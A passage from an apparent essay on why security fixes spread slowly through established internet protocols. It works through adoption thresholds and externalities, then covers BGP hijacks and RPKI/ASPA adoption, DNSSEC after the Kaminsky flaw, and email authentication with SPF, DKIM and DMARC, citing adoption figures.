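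Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. Puffert thinks the case probably meets the third-degree test, although nobody has worked out whether the gain would have justified the cost of changing the law. The case is evidence that, in retrofits, the rules about who owns the old equipment and who pays for the new can matter as much as the amount of equipment.

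Experiments have so far supported the sceptics. In a 2009 study quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and found none that stayed with an inferior product. This suggests that people coordinate better than the simple models assume. The study is weaker evidence about protocols, because its participants had no decades-old equipment to replace.

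### Why nobody moves first

Suppose 100 water companies send one another orders to open and close sluice gates, and forgers sometimes imitate these orders. Signing and checking orders costs a company £30,000 a year, and saves it £1,000 a year in damage from forgeries for every other company that also does it.

The first company to adopt loses the full £30,000 because it has no signed orders to check. With 20 others it still loses £10,000, and it may give up. With 30 others it breaks even. If all 100 companies adopt, each is £69,000 a year better off, or £6.9 million in total. It is therefore stable for nobody to sign or for everybody to sign, and companies acting separately will not get from the first outcome to the second.

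The companies could cross the threshold by agreement if at least 31 of them started on the same day. A regulator could also spend £930,000 to cover the first 31 companies' costs for a year, and each remaining company would then gain by joining without help. Paying for ten companies would probably achieve nothing. All the companies will also sign if each is confident that the rest will. David suspected that QWERTY succeeded partly because buyers expected it to win.

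This threshold exists even if the companies have never exchanged orders before, but an installed base raises it. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) analyses what happens when users can move to a new standard only gradually. Early adopters suffer disproportionately from incompatibility, because they spend the longest time on a different standard from everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard although they would do better together on the new one. If companies that sign must also run the old message format until the change is complete, at another £20,000 a year, the threshold in the example rises from 30 other companies to 50, which is the increase that premise 2 is about.

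Farrell and Saloner found that change can also happen too fast, which they call "excess momentum", because newcomers who choose a new standard need not consider the people they leave stranded on the old one. An installed base does not always slow change. Designers can reduce the problem by making the new version work with the old, but Bucknall and colleagues note that attackers can then exploit the support for outdated versions.

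### When the harm falls on someone else

The example so far assumes that each company suffers all the damage from the forged orders it obeys. In practice, much of the water would end up in other people's fields. The person who could fix a weakness is often not the one it hurts. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argued that when a system's machines belong to parties with divergent interests, incentives were becoming as important to its dependability as technical design.

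Lippard Blog's *The economics of information security* (2007) recounts a standard example, fraud at cash machines. American rules made banks liable for losses, which gave them a reason to secure their machines. British banks had no such reason because customers were liable, until Britain reversed its position. A later paper by Anderson and Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), adds that most users cannot tell good security from bad. Developers therefore earn little extra by spending more on protection.

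In the water example, a company that pays for only part of the damage also gets only part of the benefit from preventing it. The table gives a company's yearly gain or loss from signing, excluding the extra cost of running two formats.

| Other companies that sign | Company bears all the damage | Company bears 40% | Company bears 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −£30,000 | −£30,000 | −£30,000 |
| 30 | £0 | −£18,000 | −£22,500 |
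| 75 | +£45,000 | £0 | −£11,250 |
| 99 | +£69,000 | +£9,600 | −£5,250 |

At 40 per cent, the threshold rises from 30 other companies to 75. At 25 per cent there is no threshold, because a company loses money by signing even when all the others do. The 100 companies and their neighbours would still be far better off if every company signed. Getting the companies to start together would not help, because each would want to stop. They need a rule that makes signing compulsory or makes them pay for the flooded fields.

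A company that bears a quarter of the damage would also have refused to sign on the day the protocol came out, when there was no old equipment to replace. If a safety property spreads slowly because companies bear only part of the damage, the protocol's wide adoption did not make the property costly, and offering it earlier as an option would not have helped. The specification would have had to require it from the start, and companies would have had to comply.

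### The cases that nobody writes about

Even a clear case of lock-in does not show how common lock-in is, as David warned about the typewriter story. Historians and engineers write about routing, domain names, email and industrial control because protection came late there and the delay did damage. These cases are good evidence of how a retrofit gets stuck, but they do not show how often retrofits fail. If engineers had attempted 100 retrofits and 90 had gone smoothly, there would still be ten troubled ones to write about, and a reader who knew only those ten might think that retrofits always fail.

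The evidence is also biased against finding lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis rely heavily on the lack of proven examples, and in *Reason* they list rapid replacements such as Windows for DOS and personal computers for mainframes. But a technology that loses early never gets the years of development that might have made it better. Arthur expected the past to contain many such technologies, and nobody can measure how good they would have become.

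Telnet was replaced quickly compared with other protocols. It dates from the ARPANET and lets a person log in to a remote computer and type commands on it. It sends everything unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can steal the password. In 1995 someone collected passwords this way on the Helsinki University of Technology's network. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher there, wrote a replacement called SSH (Secure Shell), which encrypts the whole session and checks the server's identity, and released it for free. Within a few years SSH had become the normal way to administer servers.

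Telnet had a large installed base, but hardly any of it hindered the move to SSH. One organisation usually controlled both the server and the computers its staff logged in from, so it could install SSH at both ends and be safer the same day, whatever other organisations did. In the terms of the water example, the threshold was zero. The organisation that paid for the change was also the one that would have suffered from a stolen password. Administrators could leave Telnet running beside SSH until the last user had moved, then turn it off. They also did not have to set up a certification authority first. A user's computer could remember the server's key from the first connection and warn the user if it changed, though this leaves the first connection open to an impostor.

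Telnet survived longer on cheap cameras and home routers. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of these devices, largely by trying factory-set passwords over Telnet. Its operators then used them to flood other people's websites with traffic. Most camera owners noticed nothing and had little reason to demand safer devices.

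## Protection that works only when others adopt it: internet routing and domain names

SSH replaced Telnet quickly because one organisation could install it at both ends of a connection. Internet routing and domain names depend on many organisations, and none of them can upgrade all the others' systems. A message crossing the world, for example, passes through networks that have no contract with its sender. Protections for routing and domain names have therefore spent many years in partial deployment, in which participants who have adopted a protection must still deal with those who have not.

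### Who gains at each stage

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this period. In the model, adoption sustains itself once it passes a tipping point, similar to the water companies' threshold.

That tipping point depends on how much the first few adopters help one another. Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit follows a logarithmic curve, so early adopters add more to it than late ones. Suppose universal adoption would be worth 3 to each user and adopting costs 1.5. Under their formula, the benefit is ln(1 + 19.1x) when a share x of users has adopted, where 19.1 is e³ − 1. The benefit reaches 1.5, the cost of adopting, when 18 per cent have adopted. If the benefit rose in a straight line to the same maximum, the tipping point would be 50 per cent.

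Authentication also requires a trustworthy way to find out whether a sender signs messages. Suppose Bob can check signatures and receives an unsigned message from Alice. If he accepts it, he is open to forgery, because an attacker can pose as Alice by leaving a message unsigned. If he rejects all unsigned messages, he loses contact with everyone who has not adopted signing, which at the start is nearly everyone. The repairs to routing that have spread provide a trustworthy way to check whether a sender signs, unlike the one that has not spread.

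### How networks learn routes

The internet consists of separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. There were 87,892 of them in July 2026, according to figures from the carrier Hurricane Electric in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). They exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the engineers Kirk Lougheed and Yakov Rekhter sketched in 1989.

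1. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, along with its own network number. Engineers write the size of a block after a slash, and a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 contains 1,024 addresses and a /24 contains 256.
2. A neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front and passes it on. The list of numbers is the path.
3. A network that receives several routes to the same block usually picks the most profitable. It prefers to send traffic through a customer, who pays, then through a peer, who exchanges traffic for free, and last through a provider, whom it must pay. Among routes of equal commercial value it takes the shortest.
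4. If two announced blocks overlap, routers use the smaller one, whatever its path or price.

BGP cannot check that a network holds the block of IP addresses it announces, or that the networks listed in a path passed the announcement along. Operators can filter what their own customers announce, but a network further away depends on operators it has no relationship with to do that filtering.

### How Pakistan took YouTube offline

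In February 2008 Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube over a video it considered offensive (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, *YouTube Hijacked*, 2008). The obvious method, according to Bellovin's *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), was for each internet provider to add YouTube's addresses to a list of blocked destinations. Pakistan Telecom instead created its own route to a range of 256 addresses that included YouTube's web servers, so that its customers' requests never left the country.

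The route then spread beyond the network it was meant for. *YouTube Hijacking*, a study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, reconstructed the events of 24 February from the registry's recordings of BGP traffic. All times are UTC.

- **Before 18:47.** YouTube announced a /22, a block of 1,024 addresses.
- **18:47.** Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 within that block to PCCW Global, the carrier that connected it to the rest of the world. PCCW passed it on. Because routers prefer the smaller block, networks around the world began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. Within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it ever would.
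- **20:07.** YouTube announced the same /24. The two blocks were now equal in size, so each network chose by its usual rules, and some continued to use the Pakistani route.
- **20:18.** YouTube announced the /24 as two halves of 128 addresses each. These took priority wherever they arrived, but many operators ignore such small blocks. In a later snapshot, 21 of RIPE NCC's observation points had one of the halves and 105 had the /24.
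- **21:01.** PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's routes, two hours and 14 minutes after the first false announcement.

CircleID blames the incident, which involved no break-in, on PCCW's failure to check its customer's announcement. RIPE NCC points out that operators could already have stopped such routes by configuring their equipment properly. But most of the harm fell on YouTube and its viewers, and PCCW had been under little pressure to take these precautions.

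### Signing and checking the origin

The main fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which engineers standardised in 2012 (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption*). Five regional registries allocate the world's internet addresses, so they already know who holds each block. Under RPKI they also act as certification authorities for the holders.

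A holder uses its certified key to sign a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), a record that names an address block, the network allowed to announce it, and the smallest piece of it that the network may announce. Most holders leave the keys and the publishing to their registry. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) found that the five registries' servers distributed 91 per cent of all ROA entries.

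A signed ROA stops false announcements only when other networks check the announcements they receive against it, a process called route origin validation. A network downloads the ROAs, checks their signatures on an ordinary computer and sends its routers the resulting list. An announcement that matches a ROA is valid. One that comes from the wrong network, or covers too small a piece of a signed block, is invalid, and the router drops it. If no ROA covers the block, the router accepts the announcement as before.

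This largely solves Bob's problem. The published list shows which blocks have signed records, so a network can reject an announcement that contradicts a record without cutting off everyone who has not signed. BGP messages stay the same, and routers don't have to compute signatures.

If YouTube had signed a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) for its address block in 2008, every network that checked routes against it would have dropped the Pakistani route, because the ROA would not have listed the network that announced it. If only PCCW had checked, the route still would not have reached the rest of the world.

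Origin validation does not protect unsigned blocks, and it can fail for signed ones because an attacker can falsely name the authorized network as the origin. On 17 August 2022, an attacker announced a /24 belonging to Amazon that served the Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency. The attacker put one of Amazon's network numbers at the end of the path, as if passing along Amazon's announcement. Amazon's ROA allowed announcements for blocks as small as a /24, so the route was valid. According to Ipregistry, the attacker used a fake website to steal about $235,000 in two and a half hours. A stricter size limit would have made this harder, because the forged route would have had to compete with a genuine one for a block of the same size.

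### Checking the rest of the path

BGPsec, published as a standard in 2017, addresses forged paths directly. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, and the receiver checks the whole chain of signatures. But if one network on the path has not adopted BGPsec, the signatures are lost there and the route continues as ordinary BGP. If four networks on a five-network path have adopted it and the fifth has not, the four get no benefit from signing. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) describes BGPsec as essentially undeployed. It says computing power is no longer the main obstacle, since modern routers can handle the cryptography, and puts more weight on the work of managing keys and records.

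Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) requires much less of everyone. A network signs a list of its providers, the carriers it pays for connection. Bruijnzeels (2026) explained at a conference that anyone checking a path can then classify each step from customer to provider as confirmed by a list, ruled out by a list, or unknown because no list exists. A network rejects a route from a customer only if a list rules out one of the steps. A missing list doesn't cause a rejection, so ASPA can work before most networks have signed one.

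If Amazon had published a list of its providers, a network that checked ASPA could have rejected the Celer route, because the attacker would not have been on the list. The attacker could instead have claimed a connection through one of Amazon's real providers. APNIC (2026), the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, points out that this makes the path longer, so networks are less likely to choose it, and that the forgery works only if that provider has not published its own list.

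ASPA also catches route leaks, in which a network passes on genuine routes that it should not. A small company with two internet providers might accidentally offer each provider a route to the other and receive far more traffic than its lines can carry. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96 per cent.

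Even complete adoption would leave some weaknesses. In May 2025 a network announced a route with a corrupted optional field. Some makes of router passed it on unchanged, while others reset their connections when they received it. Within ten seconds there had been more than 150,000 routing updates, and connections were failing at Starlink and Disney, among others. Origin and path checks would not have helped, because they do not cover that field. None of these mechanisms confirms that packets follow the path a network announced.

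### How many networks sign

Counts of signed routes differ in what they measure. The US standards agency NIST runs a monitor that counts each distinct pair of address block and originating network (Internet Society, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). Madory (2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*) used it to report that, for the first time, a majority of routes were signed for IPv4, the older and more common kind of internet address. Philip Smith's weekly *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2024) counts the blocks visible from Japan. Hurricane Electric publishes its own counts, and the engineer Job Snijders tracks provider lists in a yearly review for APNIC (2026).

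| Date | What has a signed record | Share | Original count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | IPv4 routes | just over 50% | NIST |
| 31 August 2024 | IPv4 blocks | 45% | Smith |
| 14 February 2026 | IPv4 blocks | 59% | Smith |
| 26 July 2026 | IPv4 blocks | 66% | Hurricane Electric |
| January 2026 | Networks (ASPA) | about 0.5% | Snijders |
| 26 July 2026 | Networks (ASPA) | 2.5% | Hurricane Electric |

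The May 2024 majority depends on how signing is counted, since Smith's report still showed a minority of blocks signed that August. Signing was further along by traffic than by either count. Madory found that 70.3 per cent of the traffic his company observed was going to validly signed routes, because large content companies and consumer internet providers had signed early.

China then signed most of its routes in about three and a half months, once a central body decided to do so. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage there rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026, as measured by APNIC's research group. The national registry published the records on behalf of the main carriers, and a single ROA grew from 69 entries to 19,975. China's signing raised coverage across the Asia-Pacific region from 55 to 77 per cent. China signed this quickly with one of the world's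 largest installed bases, so the size of that base cannot be what had kept its coverage near zero.

The remaining blocks may be harder to sign. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) describes an American provider's block whose customers announce two smaller pieces under other network numbers. The provider needs three ROAs, and if it signs only the one for its own route, its customers' routes become invalid. Other unsigned blocks belong to organisations that have never enrolled in RPKI, including large parts of the US military. But almost half the unsigned blocks in the study were ready for signing, and many of those were in China and Korea.

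ASPA's small share is weaker evidence of resistance, because registries began to support it only in late 2025. Three of the five registries supported it by July 2026, and APNIC expected the other two to follow by the end of the year. LACNIC, the Latin American registry, cautioned in 2026 that the specification was still a draft. Some operators already use ASPA. The announcement *Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering* describes checks on the routes of all the carrier's customers and peers.

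### How many networks check

Checking routes is less common than signing them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3 per cent of the world's IPv4 routes were validly signed in February 2026, but only 26.6 per cent of measurement points were behind networks that dropped invalid routes. The share of measurement points behind such networks was 61.3 per cent in ARIN's region, which is mainly North America, and 13.2 per cent in the Asia-Pacific. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 per cent did not check at all and only 12.3 per cent had full protection.

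These figures understate protection because they count a village internet provider the same as a carrier that serves a continent. A small network that never checks routes is still safe from a bad one if its provider has already dropped it. For this reason, SIDN's *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* argues that adoption by smaller networks matters less now that the backbone carriers check.

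The spread of invalid routes is a better measure of the result. Madory found that the average invalid route reached 82.5 observation points at the start of 2022 and 62.5 in April 2024. By then, only one of the largest carriers (those that pay nobody for transit) still accepted such routes. According to Kentik's 2026 report, invalid routes usually reach at most about a third of the internet. An attack in January 2024 showed how much effect the checks already had. A hacker logged in to the registry account of the Spanish carrier Orange España, whose password was "ripeadmin", and changed its records so that many of its real routes became invalid. Networks around the world dropped those routes because of the same checks that would have contained the YouTube incident, and one route remained visible to fewer than a fifth of observers.

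Such errors help explain why operators put off checking. Signing is free or cheap, and its benefits go to the holder of the block. A network that starts to check may lose its customers' traffic because somebody else made a mistake in a ROA. Checking keeps the network's own customers from ending up at the wrong destination, but some of the benefit goes to strangers who pay it nothing. Anyone using ARIN's records must also accept a long agreement that protects the registry from lawsuits. Some operators refuse, so slightly fewer networks check routes against ARIN's records.

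### Simulations of partial adoption

Before BGPsec was finished, researchers had simulated how signed paths might spread and how much they would help along the way. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, assumed that internet providers do not care about security at all and adopt only to attract paying traffic. Their proposal had three parts:

- Networks that adopt use security only to break ties between routes that are otherwise equally good.
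- Each adopting provider equips its "stub" customers, networks with no customers of their own, with a light version that signs but doesn't check. Stubs are 85 per cent of all networks.
- Governments or industry groups persuade a few large networks to go first.

In one example, the carrier Sprint can reach a small customer equally well through either of two providers. One provider adopts signing and wins Sprint's traffic. The other loses enough traffic to competitors that it adopts signing three rounds later to win that traffic back.

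A simulation of the whole internet, then about 36,000 networks, began with five content companies and five top carriers as early adopters of secure routing. Other providers adopted it if they expected to gain more than 5 per cent in traffic. By the end, 85 per cent of networks had adopted it and 65 per cent of paths were secure. A fifth of providers never adopted it because they had no competition for their customers' traffic. When providers required a 50 per cent gain, only 53 per cent of networks adopted it even with 200 early adopters, and nearly all of those networks were stubs.

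In *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011), Bush objected that the simulation relied on false assumptions about the business. Several of the largest carriers had preferred routes through peers over routes through customers for decades. Goldberg replied there that the paper's question was which strategy would work if people had already decided they wanted signed paths. The objection still matters because the predicted competition depends on how providers choose routes.

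In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) studied how safe networks would be before all of them had adopted the protection. They assumed that every network already checked route origins and that an attacker falsely claimed a direct connection to the victim, much as in the Celer attack. They calculated how many of 39,056 networks would still choose a genuine route, on average, across all pairs of attacker and victim.

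With origin checks alone, at least 60 per cent of networks kept using the real route during an attack. These checks force the attacker to include the victim's network number in the path. This makes the false route one step longer than if the attacker claimed the address block directly, so many networks prefer the real one. The most protection that signed paths could add depended on how highly operators ranked security when choosing routes, and the study drew on a survey of 100 operators.

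| Where operators rank security | Operators who would do so | Most networks that can be safe | Maximum gain over origin checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below both | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The other 29 per cent of operators did not answer. The gains are upper limits for the best possible choice of adopters, and a realistic choice would achieve less.

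The weak result comes from downgrade attacks. A web-hosting company in the study pays for a fully signed route to the carrier Level 3. An attacker offers a false, unsigned route that is longer but free, because it goes through a peer. The company takes the false route to save money. It cannot refuse all unsigned routes, because much of the internet has no signed ones.

Together, the two simulations make a strong case against BGPsec. Gill and colleagues made adoption easy by asking operators to use security only as a tie-breaker, but that ranking gave the smallest benefit in the later study. They also wanted the largest carriers to adopt it first, but Lychev and colleagues found that signed paths did little to protect those carriers and recommended starting with the next tier down. Few operators would accept a policy that would protect networks well. No group of early adopters ever formed,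 so nobody has tested either prediction on the real internet.

BGPsec is good evidence for premise 2. It is effective when every network uses it, but it provides almost no benefit while adopters must keep accepting routes from older networks. ROAs were added to the same installed base and still came to cover most routes, because a network can check them without its neighbours' help. How hard it is to retrofit protection therefore depends on the retrofit's design as well as on how many people use the original.

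### DNSSEC and the Kaminsky flaw

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into an internet address. A user's computer usually sends the name to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver queries the servers for the root of the directory, then those for .com, then those for example.com, and stores the answer for later.

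Originally, a resolver identified a genuine reply mainly by a number between 0 and 65,535 that it had included in its question. A forger had to guess the number before the real reply arrived. If the forger failed, the resolver stored the real answer, and the forger had to wait for it to expire, often a day later, before trying again.

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way around the wait. An attacker could ask the resolver for names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver had no stored answer for any of them, so each question gave the attacker a new chance to guess. A forged reply to any of these questions could name a false server for the whole of example.com, which the resolver would store, so the attacker could take over the domain within minutes.

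Software makers jointly released a fix that July. Resolvers began sending each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels on the machine. A forger now had to guess the port as well, which raised the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to billions. Like the repair for TCP's guessable sequence numbers, the fix worked for each operator who installed it, whatever anyone else did. It made forgery much harder, but it did not authenticate the answers.

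DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, does authenticate the answers. The owner of a domain signs its records, and a resolver checks them through a chain that Ozment and Schechter describe:

1. The resolver already has the public key of the root.
2. It uses this key to check the key for .com.
3. It uses the .com key to check the key for example.com.
4. It uses that key to check the address of www.example.com.

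Each level also indicates whether the level below has adopted DNSSEC, so an attacker cannot pass off a signed domain as an unsigned one. If .com were unsigned, the owner of example.com could not complete the chain. Operators signed the root in July 2010 and .com in 2011.

DNSSEC has spread less than ROAs have. By the mid-2020s, about a third of internet users had resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures, but only 4 or 5 per cent of .com domains were signed. In routing, by contrast, signing is ahead of checking. Even RPKI makes little use of DNSSEC. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that only 22 of 90 RPKI repositories had signed the addresses of both their servers.

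Ozment and Schechter foresaw part of the problem in 2006. Signing could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed, with no obvious immediate benefit to the registry. Companies selling domain names would offer signing only if customers asked for it, and a customer who signed would gain protection only among users whose resolvers checked signatures. In the Netherlands and Sweden, the national registries gave sellers a discount for signed names, and about half or more of the domains there are now signed. As with China's ROAs, somebody with authority or money could increase adoption without replacing the older system.

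Critics such as the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argue that DNSSEC is not worth deploying. If a forged address leads a user to the wrong machine, an encrypted web connection should fail anyway, because the impostor has no certificate for the real site. Signing also creates a risk for the domain's owner, because a mistake can take the domain offline. In January 2024 a DNSSEC error in Russia's .ru domain made many sites unreachable for hours.

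Supporters of DNSSEC reply that the certificates themselves depend on DNS. A certification authority commonly issues a certificate to whoever can show control of a domain, and often tests this by looking up the domain's address or records. A forger who can deceive the authority's resolver may obtain a genuine certificate. Mail servers also use DNS to find one another, and many will deliver a message without requiring a valid certificate. The supporters have the better case on mail and the authorities' own lookups, but encryption gives the owner of an ordinary website most of the protection, so the critics are more persuasive there. DNSSEC's low uptake is therefore weaker evidence for premise 2 than BGPsec's, because many domain owners have a reasonable substitute and would have little reason to sign even if signing were easy.

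## Email: adding sender authentication through large mailbox providers

The repairs to routing and domain names spread fastest where an organization, such as the central body in China or the Dutch domain registry, could push them. Nobody has that kind of authority over email, because anyone can set up a mail server and write to anyone else. But a few companies run the mailboxes that most senders want to reach. These companies are gatekeepers, meaning that so much traffic or distribution passes through them that others must meet their conditions. Browser makers and the sites that host AI models can be gatekeepers too. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*), so a shop whose receipts don't reach Gmail has to fix the problem, even if it dislikes Google's rules.

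A large mailbox provider can give domain owners a reason to adopt sender authentication, which mostly benefits other people. If the provider refuses unauthenticated mail, an owner has to start authenticating at once, even if no other sender does.

### Two sender addresses, neither of them checked

Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) specified it for a much smaller network. Suppose a forger wants to pose as a bank that owns the domain bank.example. The forger's server connects to the victim's mail server and does the following.

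1. It gives a sender's address, bounces@forger.example, to which the other server can return error messages. Engineers call this the envelope address.
2. It names the recipient.
3. It sends the message itself, which begins with a few header lines. One of them reads "From: accounts@bank.example", and the victim's mail program displays that line.

SMTP does not require the receiving server to verify either address or compare the two. The forger could have put the bank's domain in the envelope too.

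Requiring the two addresses to match would block a lot of legitimate mail. A shop may hire a company to send its newsletter and let that company collect the error messages. A mailing list that passes on a member's message usually puts its own address on the envelope, so that it receives the error messages when subscribers' mailboxes have closed.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

Engineers left SMTP unchanged and added three optional checks that use records a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system.

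With **Sender Policy Framework (SPF)**, the bank publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope and checks whether the connecting machine's address is on it. SPF ignores the visible From line, so the forger can put forger.example in the envelope, publish a valid list for that domain, and pass. Some lists also include far too large a range of addresses, which *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) attributes to years of lax enforcement. A forger who rents a server inside one of those ranges can pass as the domain itself.

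**DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)** adds a signature to the message. The bank's server signs the body and some of the headers, including the From line, and names the domain responsible for the message. The receiver fetches that domain's public key and uses it to check the signature. But any domain can sign any message, so a valid signature from forger.example doesn't show that the message came from the bank. A missing signature is also weak evidence of forgery, because the receiver can't tell whether the bank signs its mail at all.

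**Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC)** connects these results to the address that people see. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that is aligned with the one in the From line, meaning that both belong to the same organisation. The bank also publishes a policy that asks receivers to reject messages that fail, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder), or take no specific action.

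The table shows how four messages fare, all with an address at the bank in the From line.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank sends it directly | Passes for the bank | Passes for the bank | Pass |
| A forger sends it with their own domain on the envelope | Passes for the forger | Absent, or passes for the forger | Fail |
| An alumni address forwards the bank's message unchanged | Fails | Passes for the bank | Pass |
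| A mailing list adds a footer to a bank employee's message and resends it | Passes for the list | Fails | Fail |

DMARC does not stop a forger who registers bank-support.example and authenticates it correctly, or who writes "Your Bank" as the display name beside an unrelated address. It also checks only the domain, so it does not distinguish between the bank's employees.

### Forwarding and mailing lists

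Forwarding breaks SPF because the message arrives from a machine that is not on the bank's list. A DKIM signature normally stays valid, since it travels with the message. But many mailing lists add a footer or put the list's name in the subject line, which invalidates the signature.

Rejecting mail that fails authentication can harm recipients who did nothing wrong. Suppose Alice's employer asks receiving servers to reject mail from its domain that fails authentication, and Alice posts to a gardening list. When the list resends her message to Carol, the message fails authentication and Carol's mail server rejects it. After a few such rejections, the list's software treats Carol's address as defunct and unsubscribes her.

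Herr and Levine therefore advise domains whose users might post to lists not to ask for rejection. They also forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the domain's policy asks for it. Without other evidence, a receiver should quarantine the message as suspicious. They concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. List operators have adapted by rewriting the From line, so that bob@example.com might become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Developers have spent a decade looking for a better method, but none of those they have devised is widely used.

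These rules are part of the revised DMARC standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). DMARC is now a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the standards track. The 2015 version was only informational, but large mailbox providers were already using it, which made DMARC a standard in practice about a decade before it entered the standards track.

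Mailing lists are good evidence for premise 2. People had used them for decades before DMARC, and a check on the From line would have caused far less trouble if developers had designed list software to work with it from the start.

### A policy that asks for nothing

Publishing a DMARC record with the policy "none" is a sensible way for a domain's owner to begin. Receivers may still check the domain's messages, but the owner is not asking them to treat failures differently.

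A university, for instance, may have one company sending its payslips, another sending its newsletter and a forgotten library server sending overdue notices. If it asked other mail servers to reject messages that fail authentication from the first day, some of this legitimate mail would be lost. If it instead sets its policy to "none" and provides an address for reports, other mail servers send it summaries of which machines are using its name and which messages fail. It can then correct its own systems before asking other servers to block forgeries. For domains that want to reach rejection, Herr and Levine recommend at least a month at "none" and an equal period at "quarantine".

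The policy is supposed to be temporary, but nothing makes the owner adopt a stricter one. The reports take effort to read, and a mistake under a stricter policy makes the owner lose legitimate mail.

### How many domains publish and enforce a policy

In 2015, DMARC was rare outside the large providers. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) combined a scan of the million most popular domains with more than a year of Gmail's connection records. Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook authenticated their mail, but only 1.1 per cent of more than 700,000 other mail servers had a DMARC policy. *Security by Any Other Name* (Foster, Larson and colleagues, 2015) tested how providers used authentication checks and found that SPF was common but few receivers enforced it.

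Hu and Wang (2018) found in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* that about 5 per cent of the top million domains had a DMARC record by 2018. They also sent forged messages to their own accounts at 35 mail providers. Most providers could detect the forgeries but still let some into the inbox, and only nine of the 35 put any warning on unverified mail.

Publication has since grown about tenfold. The newest counts are in Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, which covers 99,300 leading domains scanned on 14 August 2026; Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, which covers the top million; and EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report*. Chenard's company and EasyDMARC both sell help with DMARC, so they have an interest in showing that many domains still need it, but anyone can look up the records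 they counted. In the table, "enforce" means the domain's owner asks for quarantine or rejection.

| Domains counted | Date | Publish a record | Publish and enforce | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,300 of the top 100,000 | August 2026 | 58% | 37% | Chenard |
| Top 1 million | July 2026 | 46% | 22% | Berezin |
| Top 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52% | 23% | EasyDMARC |

Estimates of DMARC adoption depend heavily on the sample. DMARCguard found DMARC records on 30.4 per cent of a list of 5.5 million domains, and cites a count of 73.3 million domains in which only 14.9 per cent had one. Many obscure domains send no mail, but a forger can still put them in a From line. SPF, which is older and simpler, is more common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5 per cent of 12 million domains.

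Even popular domains seldom move to a stricter DMARC policy. For *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) scanned the top 100,000 domains daily from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6 to 58.4 per cent. At the start, 51.2 per cent of valid records gave recipients no protection. This figure includes records that protected the main domain but exempted subdomains such as support.bank.example. Of the 19,625 domains that were collecting reports without any protection in April, only about 11 per cent had moved to full quarantine or rejection by December.

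APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) is more pessimistic. It attributes the growth of strict policies largely to newcomers and suggests that the reports may not work. The daily scans offer slightly more evidence that the reports help. Of the domains that switched to a reject policy with reporting enabled, fewer than a fifth came directly from having no record.

### The bulk-sender rules

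In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would set conditions for senders of bulk mail from the following February. Google's *Email sender guidelines* distinguish two groups. Everyone who writes to a personal Gmail account must have SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to such accounts must also:

- have both SPF and DKIM;
- publish a DMARC record, for which the policy "none" is enough;
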